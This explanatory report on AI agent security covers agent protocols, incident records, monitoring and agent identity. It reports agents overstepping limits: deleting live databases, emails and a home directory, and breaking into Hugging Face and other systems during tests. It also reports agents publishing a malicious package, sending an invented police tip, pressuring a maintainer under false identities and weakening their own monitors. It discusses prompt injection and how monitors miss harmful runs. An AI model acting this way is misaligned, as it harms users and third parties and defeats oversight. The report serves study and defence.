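The worms of the early 2000s exposed a different delay, between the release of a patch and its installation. In 2001, Code Red infected Microsoft web servers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. The patch worked, but each administrator had to hear about it and install it. The Blaster worm exploited the same kind of delay on Windows computers in 2003. The following year, a major update to Windows XP pressed users to turn on automatic updating, so that their computers would regularly check for patches, download them and install them.

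This arrangement let a few vendors repair a very large number of machines. The vendors had to write the patches anyway, and owners had almost nothing left to do. Nobody had to wait for others to adopt, because a patch made a computer safer even if the computers around it were unpatched.

Many computers remained unpatched even with automatic updating, as Conficker showed. Patches also did little against the Love Bug of 2000, which spread when people opened an email attachment.

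Updates can also introduce problems, since users have to trust whoever supplies them. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that users came to trust over fifteen versions. A later version secretly copied users' emails to an outside server.

### The argument about agent protocols

Bucknall and colleagues expect agent protocols to face the same obstacles that internet protocols did. MCP becomes more useful as more agents and tools support it, which discourages people from leaving the version everyone else uses. If its designers neglect security now, they may build up a "security deficit" that becomes harder to fix with each new server.

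A dispute from April 2026 illustrates the problem. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the agent's software starts them with a command from a configuration file. The security company OX Security disclosed that the official MCP software passes this command to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can influence the file may therefore be able to run any program. One proposed fix would have allowed only verified servers to start, but it would have broken how every existing local server launches. Developers would have had to publish new descriptions of their servers, and the makers of agent software would have had to enforce the rule.

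Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the configuration file is trustworthy. It said application developers should add the safeguards. This position has some merit, because an attacker who can edit a program's configuration has often gained considerable access already. But it means each developer has to solve the problem separately, and a common fix will become more disruptive as the number of servers grows.

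Bucknall and colleagues draw three possible measures from the history of HTTPS: free automated checks of MCP servers, default warnings when an agent connects to an unverified server, and requirements from governments or large companies. They caution that such measures can spread a secure method only after somebody has defined it and added it to the protocol. For many critical features, nobody has done this yet. HTTPS was further along in 2000, because the method already existed and only had to be adopted.

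Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure whether MCP already has a security deficit. They argue that the conditions for one are present and call for empirical studies. Their historical cases all involve slow adoption, and Anderson and Moore's example of SSH suggests that a wider selection would show less delay.

Bucknall and colleagues treat the internet's difficulties as a lower bound on those that agent protocols could face, which goes further than their evidence. MCP's maintainers introduced one way of authorising access in March 2025 and moved to another that November, keeping the first as a fallback. That is very fast by the internet's standards. They also control the official development kits that many servers depend on, so a safer default could reach many servers through an ordinary update. The concentration of control that the paper criticises might make such a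 change easier to agree on. Server developers would still have to install the new kit, and some will have stopped maintaining their servers by then.

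## What has gone wrong with AI agents so far?

The most serious known break-ins by AI agents happened while developers were training or testing them. In ordinary use, the best-documented failures involve agents deleting data. In other cases, an attacker turns a tool against its users, while the agent may be doing exactly what its user asked. These groups need to be considered separately because an agent under test often runs with fewer safeguards than a finished product, and the attacker is mainly responsible for a malicious tool.

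### Deleted databases and emails

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published his account that weekend in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, where developers try out changes before they go live. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing its web addresses. The volume held both the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

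Nobody could have intervened in that time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than thirty hours later Railway still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. He restored a three-month-old backup. The loss also affected third parties. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

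Railway eventually recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway now applies the delay to both.

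Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether users could limit a token's access. Crane says every Railway token gives full control, because users cannot limit one to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Both may be partly right. Railway let users limit a token to one project or environment, but none of the three kinds of token Abdelwahab describes is limited to a single operation, such as managing web addresses.

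Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, a written explanation that lists the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked for an explanation will produce one whether or not it matches what led to the earlier action. Railway's record of the request is much better evidence of what happened.

A similar case had occurred nine months earlier on Replit, a platform for building software with AI. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, reports that a coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The agent had received repeated instructions not to make changes. PocketOS had also given its agent written safety rules. The instructions did not stop either agent, and both had enough access to do the damage.

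An agent can also lose instructions it was given. The open-source agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence division, although she had told it to wait for her approval. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a harness may replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), she believes that such a summary left out her instruction. A harness can guard against this by storing the need for approval outside the conversation and blocking deletions until the user agrees.

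The same paper describes how a sub-agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's location wrong and deleted the user's home directory, where people keep their personal files.

An agent may also cause harm through another person. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list kept by a security vendor, describes an engineer at Meta who asked an internal agent to analyse a question on a company forum. The agent posted its answer without permission, a colleague acted on the advice, and a data breach followed. An employer monitoring only for dangerous commands would probably have missed this, because all the agent did was write a forum post.

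### The Postmark server

Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial Postmark server that began secretly copying its users' emails after an update. The victims included anyone who had written or received those emails, as well as the people who had installed the server.

An agent using such a server can appear to work perfectly, because the emails it sends arrive and its own log shows successful tasks. To notice the theft, somebody has to inspect the new version's code or watch where the server sends data. Users can then remove the server and replace any passwords or keys that the emails contained, but they cannot get the copied emails back.

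The Postmark server did real harm, whereas many reports of attacks on agents describe demonstrations. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* classes this as a demonstrated attack, because nobody documented harm to a customer, and the Replit deletion as realised harm. A reader who counts both as "incidents" will overestimate how much damage agents have done, although the demonstration is still a good reason to fix the flaw.

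### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its live infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agent system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download, but it was still checking whether the breach had affected partner or customer data.

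Hugging Face detected the intrusion of 11–13 July itself and analysed it largely with its own AI tools, but did not publicly identify whose agents were responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, referred only to "an AI agent framework". OpenAI found that same day that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. Hugging Face had noticed the attack first but did not control the agents, whereas OpenAI could have switched them off.

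The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) traces the attack to a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard test of hacking skill, and says that no human directed the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR said they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

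Agents built by OpenAI also used DSEwiki, a German website for programmers. Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026) reports that the agents left about 18,000 messages there, exchanging answers to test questions and tips for getting around restrictions. Outside researchers discovered the messages and published their findings on 4 September. They believe OpenAI knew about the activity and failed to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the researchers had refused to show it the findings beforehand, and that it had mentioned such incidents in a recent report. Because anyone can edit the site, this was closer to mass vandalism than to a break-in, but the site's owners had not agreed to host OpenAI's agents.

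### Anthropic's disclosures and the Medicare portal

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic mainly blamed the harness and mistakes in running the tests, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Either company could have prevented the break-ins by disconnecting the machines.

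One of the models also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. As in the Postmark case, the owners of those systems had installed a tool that turned out to be harmful, but this time an agent under test had made it rather than a criminal. Separately, one of Anthropic's models sent an invented tip to the police in Philadelphia, and the incident went undetected for 72 days.

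The breach of the Medicare portal run by the government agency Services Australia also belongs with the incidents from training and testing. The portal is a live public service, but TechRadar lists it among the outside systems that agents reached during training or evaluation, and says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Neither the agency nor an OpenAI customer had deployed the agent. This classification relies on an executive's summary of what the developers disclosed, and the article does not describe what the agent did inside the portal.

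### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 4 August that agents had acted outside their limits in some of its tests. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, AISI had given advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge in July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real projects or people. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

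No attacker had told the agents to do this. US guidance published in October calls such an event a control incident, which it defines as a significant action that no operator or attacker told the agent to take and that breaches the limits set on its task or its oversight.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this rate applies to the conditions of AISI's test, not to agents on the market in general. AISI wanted to find out the most the agents could do, so it deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It also set them a hacking task, which makes an attack on a real system far more likely than an everyday task such as ordering supplies would. A different task, or the same task with the safeguards on, could give a very different figure.

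### What do the incident collections count?

Several groups collect reports of agent incidents, and their totals range from 30 to 695. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 since 2022, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site. *The Agent Incident Registry* covers roughly the same years and has 487 records. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) gathered 253 incidents and verified 244. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched 3,754 records from two general AI incident databases for agent products and an "agentic" tag, and kept 695.

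| Collection | Incidents | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna database | 30 | Deletions, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls, among others |
| *Replication of Agentic Security Events* | 244 | 72 incidents "in the wild", with the rest from other settings |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | 487 | Both realised harm and demonstrated attacks |
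| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | 695 | Breakdowns between agents and the people who use or encounter them |

Most of this variation probably comes from what each group chose to include. ITWeb does not give the Vienna database's criteria, so readers of its report cannot tell whether the 30 cases are a complete list of severe ones or a small sample of a larger group. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, fewer than a third of the verified incidents happened in the wild.

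Even a single event can be hard to count. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, or about 700 if each participating agent counts separately. TechRadar's article says that four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, while its author's own tally is over 80. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays a much larger figure from Axios, which relied on unnamed sources. That figure covers episodes still under investigation and includes some routine internal tests, so it cannot be compared with the number of confirmed break-ins.

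These collections also depend on who chooses to report. The AI Incident Database, one of the two sources for the 695, relies on submissions from the public and experts. MIT, which runs a tracker based on that database, warns that voluntary reporting leads to sampling bias. A company that restores a backup after an agent's mistake has little reason to tell anyone. The PocketOS incident became well known because the company's founder wrote a furious public post, and it might otherwise have gone unrecorded.

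Openness can make a developer look worse than its competitors. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a model's tests, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference may mostly reflect how much each developer published. Companies shared two more incidents anonymously, and METR cannot rule out that companies missed or did not report much more severe ones.

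Public reports may also be wrong or out of date. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", although Railway says it recovered all the data. The incident still caused an outage and lost working days.

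Investigators need more than a news report to find the cause of an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident databases rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history. Without these records, investigators may know that an agent deleted files but not whether it misread an instruction, lost track of one, or followed one from an attacker.

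*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests that because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That seems right for total harm, but we can't work out how often agents fail from a lower bound on the number of incidents.

### The Cloud Security Alliance surveys

Surveys can reach companies that never report an incident publicly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, published two within a week in April 2026, and their results differed noticeably.

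In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, 65% said they had experienced at least one incident involving an AI agent in the previous year. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) put the share at 47%, based on 445 respondents surveyed in September and November 2025. The two surveys had different questionnaires and may have reached different kinds of companies, so the higher figure in January does not show that incidents became more common.

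Token Security, which sells products for controlling agents' identities, paid for the first survey and helped write its questions. Zenity, which sells agent security software, did the same for the second. The alliance's own analysts interpreted the results, but the wording of a questionnaire can still influence the answers, for example by defining "incident" broadly. People who have had trouble with agents may also be more willing to answer a survey about them.

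Of the organisations in the first survey that had an incident, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses. The alliance's announcement gives these percentages, and The Paypers, a payments news site, makes clear that they cover only organisations that had an incident. Since 65% of respondents had one, the shares of all respondents are about 40%, 28% and 23%. The announcement also says that no respondent reported zero material business impact. It would be surprising if every agent incident at these companies had done material harm, so respondents may have left out minor mistakes and near misses (events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not).

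Respondents may not know about all their incidents. In the first survey, 82% had discovered agents they did not know they were running. In the second, only 16% were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents. The surveys could overstate how common incidents are because of who answered and how the questions were worded, but they could also understate it because companies miss incidents. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

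### Why is there no failure rate for ordinary use?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, such as tasks attempted or hours of operation. The incident collections include only some of the failures and don't count the opportunities. AISI has both numbers, but for unusual tests. The surveys count organisations, so a company whose agents complete a million tasks in a year and expose one customer file counts the same towards the 65% as a company whose agents fail at every tenth task.

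For the same reason, a growing list of incidents doesn't show that agents are becoming less reliable. If agents do ten times as many tasks while incidents triple, the rate per task falls by 70%. The use of agents is growing fast, but the Agentic AI Foundation's figure for ChatGPT tool calls shows only relative growth, so it can't be used as the denominator of an incident rate.

A single rate for all agents would also be of limited use. Programmers' assistants dominate current use, so the average would mostly describe them, and the furniture maker would learn little from it about how often a purchasing agent pays the wrong account. The furniture maker would need to know how many payments similar agents had attempted, how many went wrong and roughly how much money was lost. Banks, suppliers and the companies running the agents each have part of that information in their own logs.

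## Who can see what deployed agents are doing?

An agent's actions can leave evidence in six places: the model, the harness, the host computer, the network, the identity system and the service that receives the action. These records are usually spread across several organisations, and each record lacks something an investigator would need.

### The six sources of evidence

The company that hosts the model, which is often also its developer, can record the input, output, time and customer account for each call to the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the host observes nothing beyond these calls. It cannot see the agent's tools, the computer the agent runs on or the effects of its actions. If a deployer runs an open model on its own machines, no outside company has even this record.

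The harness carries out the model's decisions, so it can log every tool call, its result and any human approval. A deployer that runs its own harness holds this log, but if a company rents a finished agent, the vendor holds the log. The harness does not record what happens inside a tool. The furniture maker's log would show that the agent asked the supplier's server for an invoice, but not how the server produced it. An agent with enough access could tamper with the log. According to TechRadar, agents have weakened their own monitors, so companies should keep records where the agent cannot reach them.

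The host computer can record which programs ran and which files they changed. This record may include actions missing from the agent harness's log, such as those of a script that the agent wrote and then ran. It will show that a file was deleted, but not whether the user wanted it deleted.

Network equipment records which addresses a machine contacted, when, and how much data it sent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary US guidance published in October 2026, recommends sending any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway. A gateway might flag a tool sending data to an unfamiliar address. But web encryption hides the content of traffic from the network's owner, so unless the gateway decrypts it, a payment to a thief looks like any other connection to the bank.

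The identity system checks credentials and records which credential requested access to which service. The deployer, or a company it pays to manage logins, holds this record. If the agent uses the clerk's login, the record does not show whether the agent or the clerk made the request. TechRadar criticises the October guidance because its list of things to monitor covers the model, harness, host and network but omits identity. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and it tells them to limit each agent's access. The omission matters more to an ordinary deployer, which may be unable to see the model's records and have to rely on its own.

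Finally, the service that receives the action keeps its own record, such as the bank's entry for a payment. This is usually the best evidence of what happened, because the agent did not write it. But the bank's entry doesn't show why the agent paid.

Even together, conventional records may miss the most important step. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* covers a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, with more than 400 participants. Participants warned that monitoring networks, computers and identities may not capture prompt injection, because the attack is a piece of text and every later action uses a valid credential. One of their priorities was to record more of the model's reasoning. That could help investigators, although such reasoning may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's "confession".

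### Who could trace the false invoice?

When the thief's email leads the purchasing agent to pay the hinge supplier's invoice into the wrong account, five parties each hold part of the evidence.

| Party | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Email host | The message and the server that sent it | Whether anyone acted on it |
| Model's host | The text of the email and the model's decision to pay | Whether the payment went through |
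| Furniture maker | The tool call, the credential and the bank's confirmation | That the new bank details are false |
| Bank | The amount, time and receiving account | Why the agent used a new account |
| Hinge supplier | Its real bank details and an unpaid invoice | The email and the payment |

The furniture maker's log records the task as successful. Only the supplier could tell that the bank details are wrong, and it has no reason to check until the money fails to arrive. The furniture maker can then collect most of the other records, because it is a customer of the companies that hold them.

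A stranger harmed by the agent would find this much harder. Chocron and colleagues point out that the traffic from the July attack contained no standard way for Hugging Face to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to the account running it. An authorised investigator places a distinctive piece of text, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The model's host then searches its logs from a narrow period for that text and finds the account responsible. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the agent's operator was not trying to evade it. The method depends on the host keeping logs and cooperating, and it does not cover agents whose operators run the model themselves.

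Reid and colleagues recommend a log that follows the whole chain of agents, including every handoff, with a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. A company that runs all the agents can build this log alone. When the chain crosses into another company, both companies have to agree on what to record and who may read it.

### From logging to intervention

Monitoring usually has four stages. The software logs what the agent does, an automated check screens the log for signs of trouble, a person reviews the suspicious cases, and a person or an automated system intervenes.

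According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a thorough log would record the task behind an action, the agent's permissions at the time, the tool's inputs and outputs, and any rule or approval that allowed the action. It would also link each decision to the information that led to it. These links take the most resources to store and search, but in the false invoice case they would let the investigator trace the payment back to the email.

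Each log entry can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later alters an entry, it will no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next one. This does not reveal entries that were false or incomplete when the harness wrote them.

Some platforms lack basic monitoring tools. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that users of Agentverse, a service that hosts agents, could read only recent log entries, could not trace a run through its steps and received no alerts about unexpected behaviour. Some other products offer detailed tracing. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a system in which the software running each agent regularly sends a "heartbeat" to show that it is still reporting. The heartbeat does not show whether the agent is behaving well, though a deployer may mistake it for evidence of that. To judge what the agent did, an operator needs the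 record of its authorisation and, where available, a receipt from the service.

Automated screening checks an agent's actions against fixed rules or its past behaviour. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, suggests tracking which tools an agent uses, how often, with what inputs and at what cost. For the furniture maker, a first payment to a new account or a sudden run of deletions would be an obvious warning sign.

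An alert is useful only if it arrives while somebody can still act. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) notes that tools for observing agents generally collect data for later inspection and do not affect the agent while it runs. No reviewer could have acted in time to save PocketOS's database. When an action would finish before a reviewer could respond, the harness or the service has to hold the request until it passes a check.

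*SoK* describes several ways to intervene without switching the agent off. The harness can block tools that change anything, simulate their actions, or hold each action until a person approves it. The deployer can also revoke the agent's credentials and restrict its outgoing traffic, while saving the session for investigators.

Pauses delay legitimate work, so deployers have to choose where to use them. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, the action is hard to reverse, or the agent has features such as long-term memory and the freedom to choose its tools. (Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups.) By this reasoning, the furniture maker could just log its agent's stock checks, but should hold any payment to a new account until the clerk has telephoned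 the supplier.

### Why an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms

Harmful runs are probably rare, which makes screening harder than a monitor's accuracy suggests. In an invented example, a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
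|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by one monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Flagged by a second, independent monitor too | 81 | about 100 | about 181 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, or about one in 112. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 840 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 100 people. The reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless runs and might start to dismiss alerts without much thought.

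Running a second check of the same quality on the flagged runs removes most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first check's. It keeps 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Nearly half of the remaining alerts are real, and a reviewer can get through them in about 15 hours. However, the company misses 19 harmful runs instead of 10.

Independence is doubtful in practice. Two monitors may use the same language model, or different models trained on similar data, and both may read the same log. If one wrongly flags an unusual but honest invoice, the other is then likely to flag it too. If the second monitor repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 remain instead of 100. A shared weakness also makes a second monitor less useful for catching what the first one missed, since a well-written false email may get past both.

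Checks that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. For example, the bank could compare the name on the invoice with the name on the receiving account, without reading the email that fooled the agent. Decoys are another option. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October guidance suggests placing "canaries" where only an agent outside its limits would touch them. A fake password file should cause few false alarms because no normal task requires it, but it catches only agents that look for passwords, so paying the invoice would not trigger it.

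### NIST's report on monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected experts' views on what makes monitoring difficult in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST. They drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. They divided monitoring by what it checks: whether a system still works as intended, stays available, serves its users well, resists attack, follows the rules or benefits society.

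This idea of monitoring covers more than looking for harmful actions, and its different purposes can require different data. For example, data on uptime and user satisfaction might not reveal that a purchasing agent is paying the wrong account.

Participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring methods. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They also described logs scattered across different systems, high costs, a shortage of qualified staff and little incentive to share information. Several asked who should do the monitoring and who should act on the findings, questions that Rao and colleagues leave open.

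To learn that a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs, someone has to find the 10% it missed. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that reliable labels for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. A company may therefore know fairly well how many alerts were false but have little idea how many harmful runs went undetected.

The report gives a useful list of problems but doesn't measure how common they are. Its evidence stops in June 2025, before much of the growth in agents that act on outside systems, so some gaps may have narrowed and others become more serious.

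### Does monitoring at scale exist?

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that monitoring does not yet exist "in any mature form" for the number and complexity of agents that companies are deploying. Srikumar works at Partnership on AI and Nguyen at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

Srikumar and Nguyen describe a hypothetical bank whose agents check new clients' identities, credit histories and compliance risks. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive, and other companies would still hold part of the data. Automated screening would add computing costs. People would then have to review the alerts, which takes knowledge of banking as well as security, because a flagged decision could be a defensible judgement or discrimination. They note that security analysts already struggle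 with thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

Their essay makes an argument and does not survey what companies have built. Tools for tracing one company's agents clearly exist. Their case is stronger on monitoring in real time and across companies, and it fits the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that few respondents were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents. Rao and colleagues reach similar conclusions, but they cite Srikumar's earlier work, and one of her colleagues at Partnership on AI reviewed their drafts, so the two sources are not fully independent.

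Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor high-stakes agents closely and others lightly, rather than basing the level of monitoring on engineering budgets. This seems sensible, although a company can misjudge the stakes. Meta's internal agent only posted advice on a forum, but Srikumar and Nguyen report that data remained exposed for two hours in what appears to be the same incident.

They also point to network security, where companies cut costs by logging perhaps one in 1,000 packets. A sample like this is useful for estimating traffic but is likely to miss rare events. In the example with 100 harmful runs a day, a log of one run in 1,000 would include a harmful run about once every ten days.

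The furniture maker needs both to restrict its agents and to monitor them. A spending cap limits the loss from a fraud, even one that nobody foresaw, but it won't reveal that the fraud has happened. Some people would rather restrict agents than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted, which understates what a restriction like the spending cap can do.

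### What developers publish about their own monitoring

Developers have published some details of their monitoring methods and costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which screen a model's outputs for policy violations, once added about 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on every output and a more thorough one only on those the light check flags. This is encouraging evidence that screening can add little to computing costs. But a classifier that recognises forbidden text may not detect an ordinary-looking payment to the wrong account.

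Anthropic has also described Clio, a tool that finds broad patterns in how people use its models. Rao and colleagues note that Clio's creators acknowledge it cannot determine for certain what users intend or show the full effects of their use.

Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring agents that write code and act on its own internal systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote its warning that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". A developer should find its internal agents the easiest to monitor, because it controls the model, the harness and most of the surrounding systems.

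None of these accounts includes the share of harmful actions that monitoring catches in ordinary use, or the number of false alarms. Incidents from training and testing suggest that developers can miss a lot. One is the case of the invented police tip. In another, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar.

### Monitoring the whole ecosystem

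Some problems show up only in data from many deployers. If a thief sends the same false email to 300 manufacturers, each one sees a single odd payment. The company that hosts their agents' model might find the same text in 300 accounts, and a bank might notice payments from unrelated firms arriving in one account. Either could warn the manufacturers much earlier than one of them could warn the rest.

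Nobody has a complete view of what deployed agents are doing, and Rao and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of monitoring out of their report. Public repositories show how many tools people have published, as in Stein's count of MCP servers, but not how often agents use private ones. Model hosts can count calls from their own customers. Websites can count visits from agents that identify themselves, but may mistake other agents for people.

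Researchers could count the machines infected with the Conficker worm through the domain names those machines contacted, but agents have no equivalent set of addresses that they all contact. Open models make any count even less complete because their developers may not know who is running them.

A shared log format would let companies combine their records. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest it should cover which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* announces work on a wider framework for monitoring agents. Both are proposals, and neither would require a company to share its records.

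### The EU's monitoring duties

The EU AI Act imposes monitoring duties only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that the Act treats record-keeping and human oversight as separate requirements. Article 12 requires that a system can log events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively during use, so even perfect logs would not satisfy both articles if nobody read them.

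Article 72 adds post-market monitoring. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems, an unusual requirement because it extends beyond the company's own product. Deployers may supply some of the data.

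These duties will have little practical effect until the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Even after those dates, an agent that only buys hinges would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Jenkins and colleagues add that the Act assigns duties to roles such as provider and deployer, which do not clearly fit a workflow with many contributors.

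### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Better monitoring lets more people read more about what others do. The purchasing agent's log may include private emails, staff names and the prices the furniture maker has negotiated. Jenkins and colleagues give the harder example of a medical agent. It must leave an audit trail because its mistakes could be catastrophic, but that trail may contain intimate details about patients. Someone with access to the records could also use them for a purpose the patients never agreed to.

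Removing names from records of an agent's activities may not be enough to protect its user's privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of those activities can help an outsider identify the user. They also note that the law may forbid a company from sharing personal data without consent, and that its contracts may promise customers confidentiality. These obligations are real, although companies may also invoke privacy to hide embarrassing failures.

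Agents can be monitored without giving everyone the full log. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping several layers of records, each readable by different people, with a way to disclose only the part relevant to an incident. To investigate the false invoice, the bank needs the payment request and the email that prompted it, but not the rest of the mailbox. Chocron and colleagues propose a similarly limited search, in which the host looks for one piece of text in a short period and returns only the matching sessions.

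How long to keep the records is harder to decide. Deleting them early protects people if the log leaks, but nobody knows in advance which emails an investigator will need. TechRadar's article gives 90 days as a typical retention period for audit logs. OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare portal breach after 84 days, so an organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had six days left to save its oldest evidence.

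## How can an agent be identified and its access withdrawn?

A log is more useful if it shows which agent acted, for whom and with whose permission. The same information lets a company withdraw one agent's access without shutting out everyone else. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identification as part of "agent infrastructure", the technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that influence how it interacts with the world. The paper compares training a model to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which affect every driver, however well trained.

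They give agent infrastructure three functions:

- It attributes actions to a particular agent, and to the person or company behind it.
- It shapes how agents interact with others. For example, a website could give agents a separate channel and close it during an attack, while human visitors carry on as normal.
- It helps people detect and remedy harm, for instance by reporting an incident or undoing what an agent did.

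Much of this is a research agenda, and some parts will be easier to introduce than others. Chan and colleagues note that a company can benefit from a way to undo its own agent's mistakes even if nobody else has one. An identifier, however, is useful only if other parties recognise it.

### Identity and authentication

Suppose the purchasing agent has ordered 400 hinges and asks a haulage company's agent to arrange collection. Both agents are now contacting the supplier, which needs to identify them.

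Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity, because many customers may use the same model and software. The furniture maker alone might run three purchasing agents with different budgets. Chan and colleagues also propose "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The link need not be public and could be visible only to authorised people.

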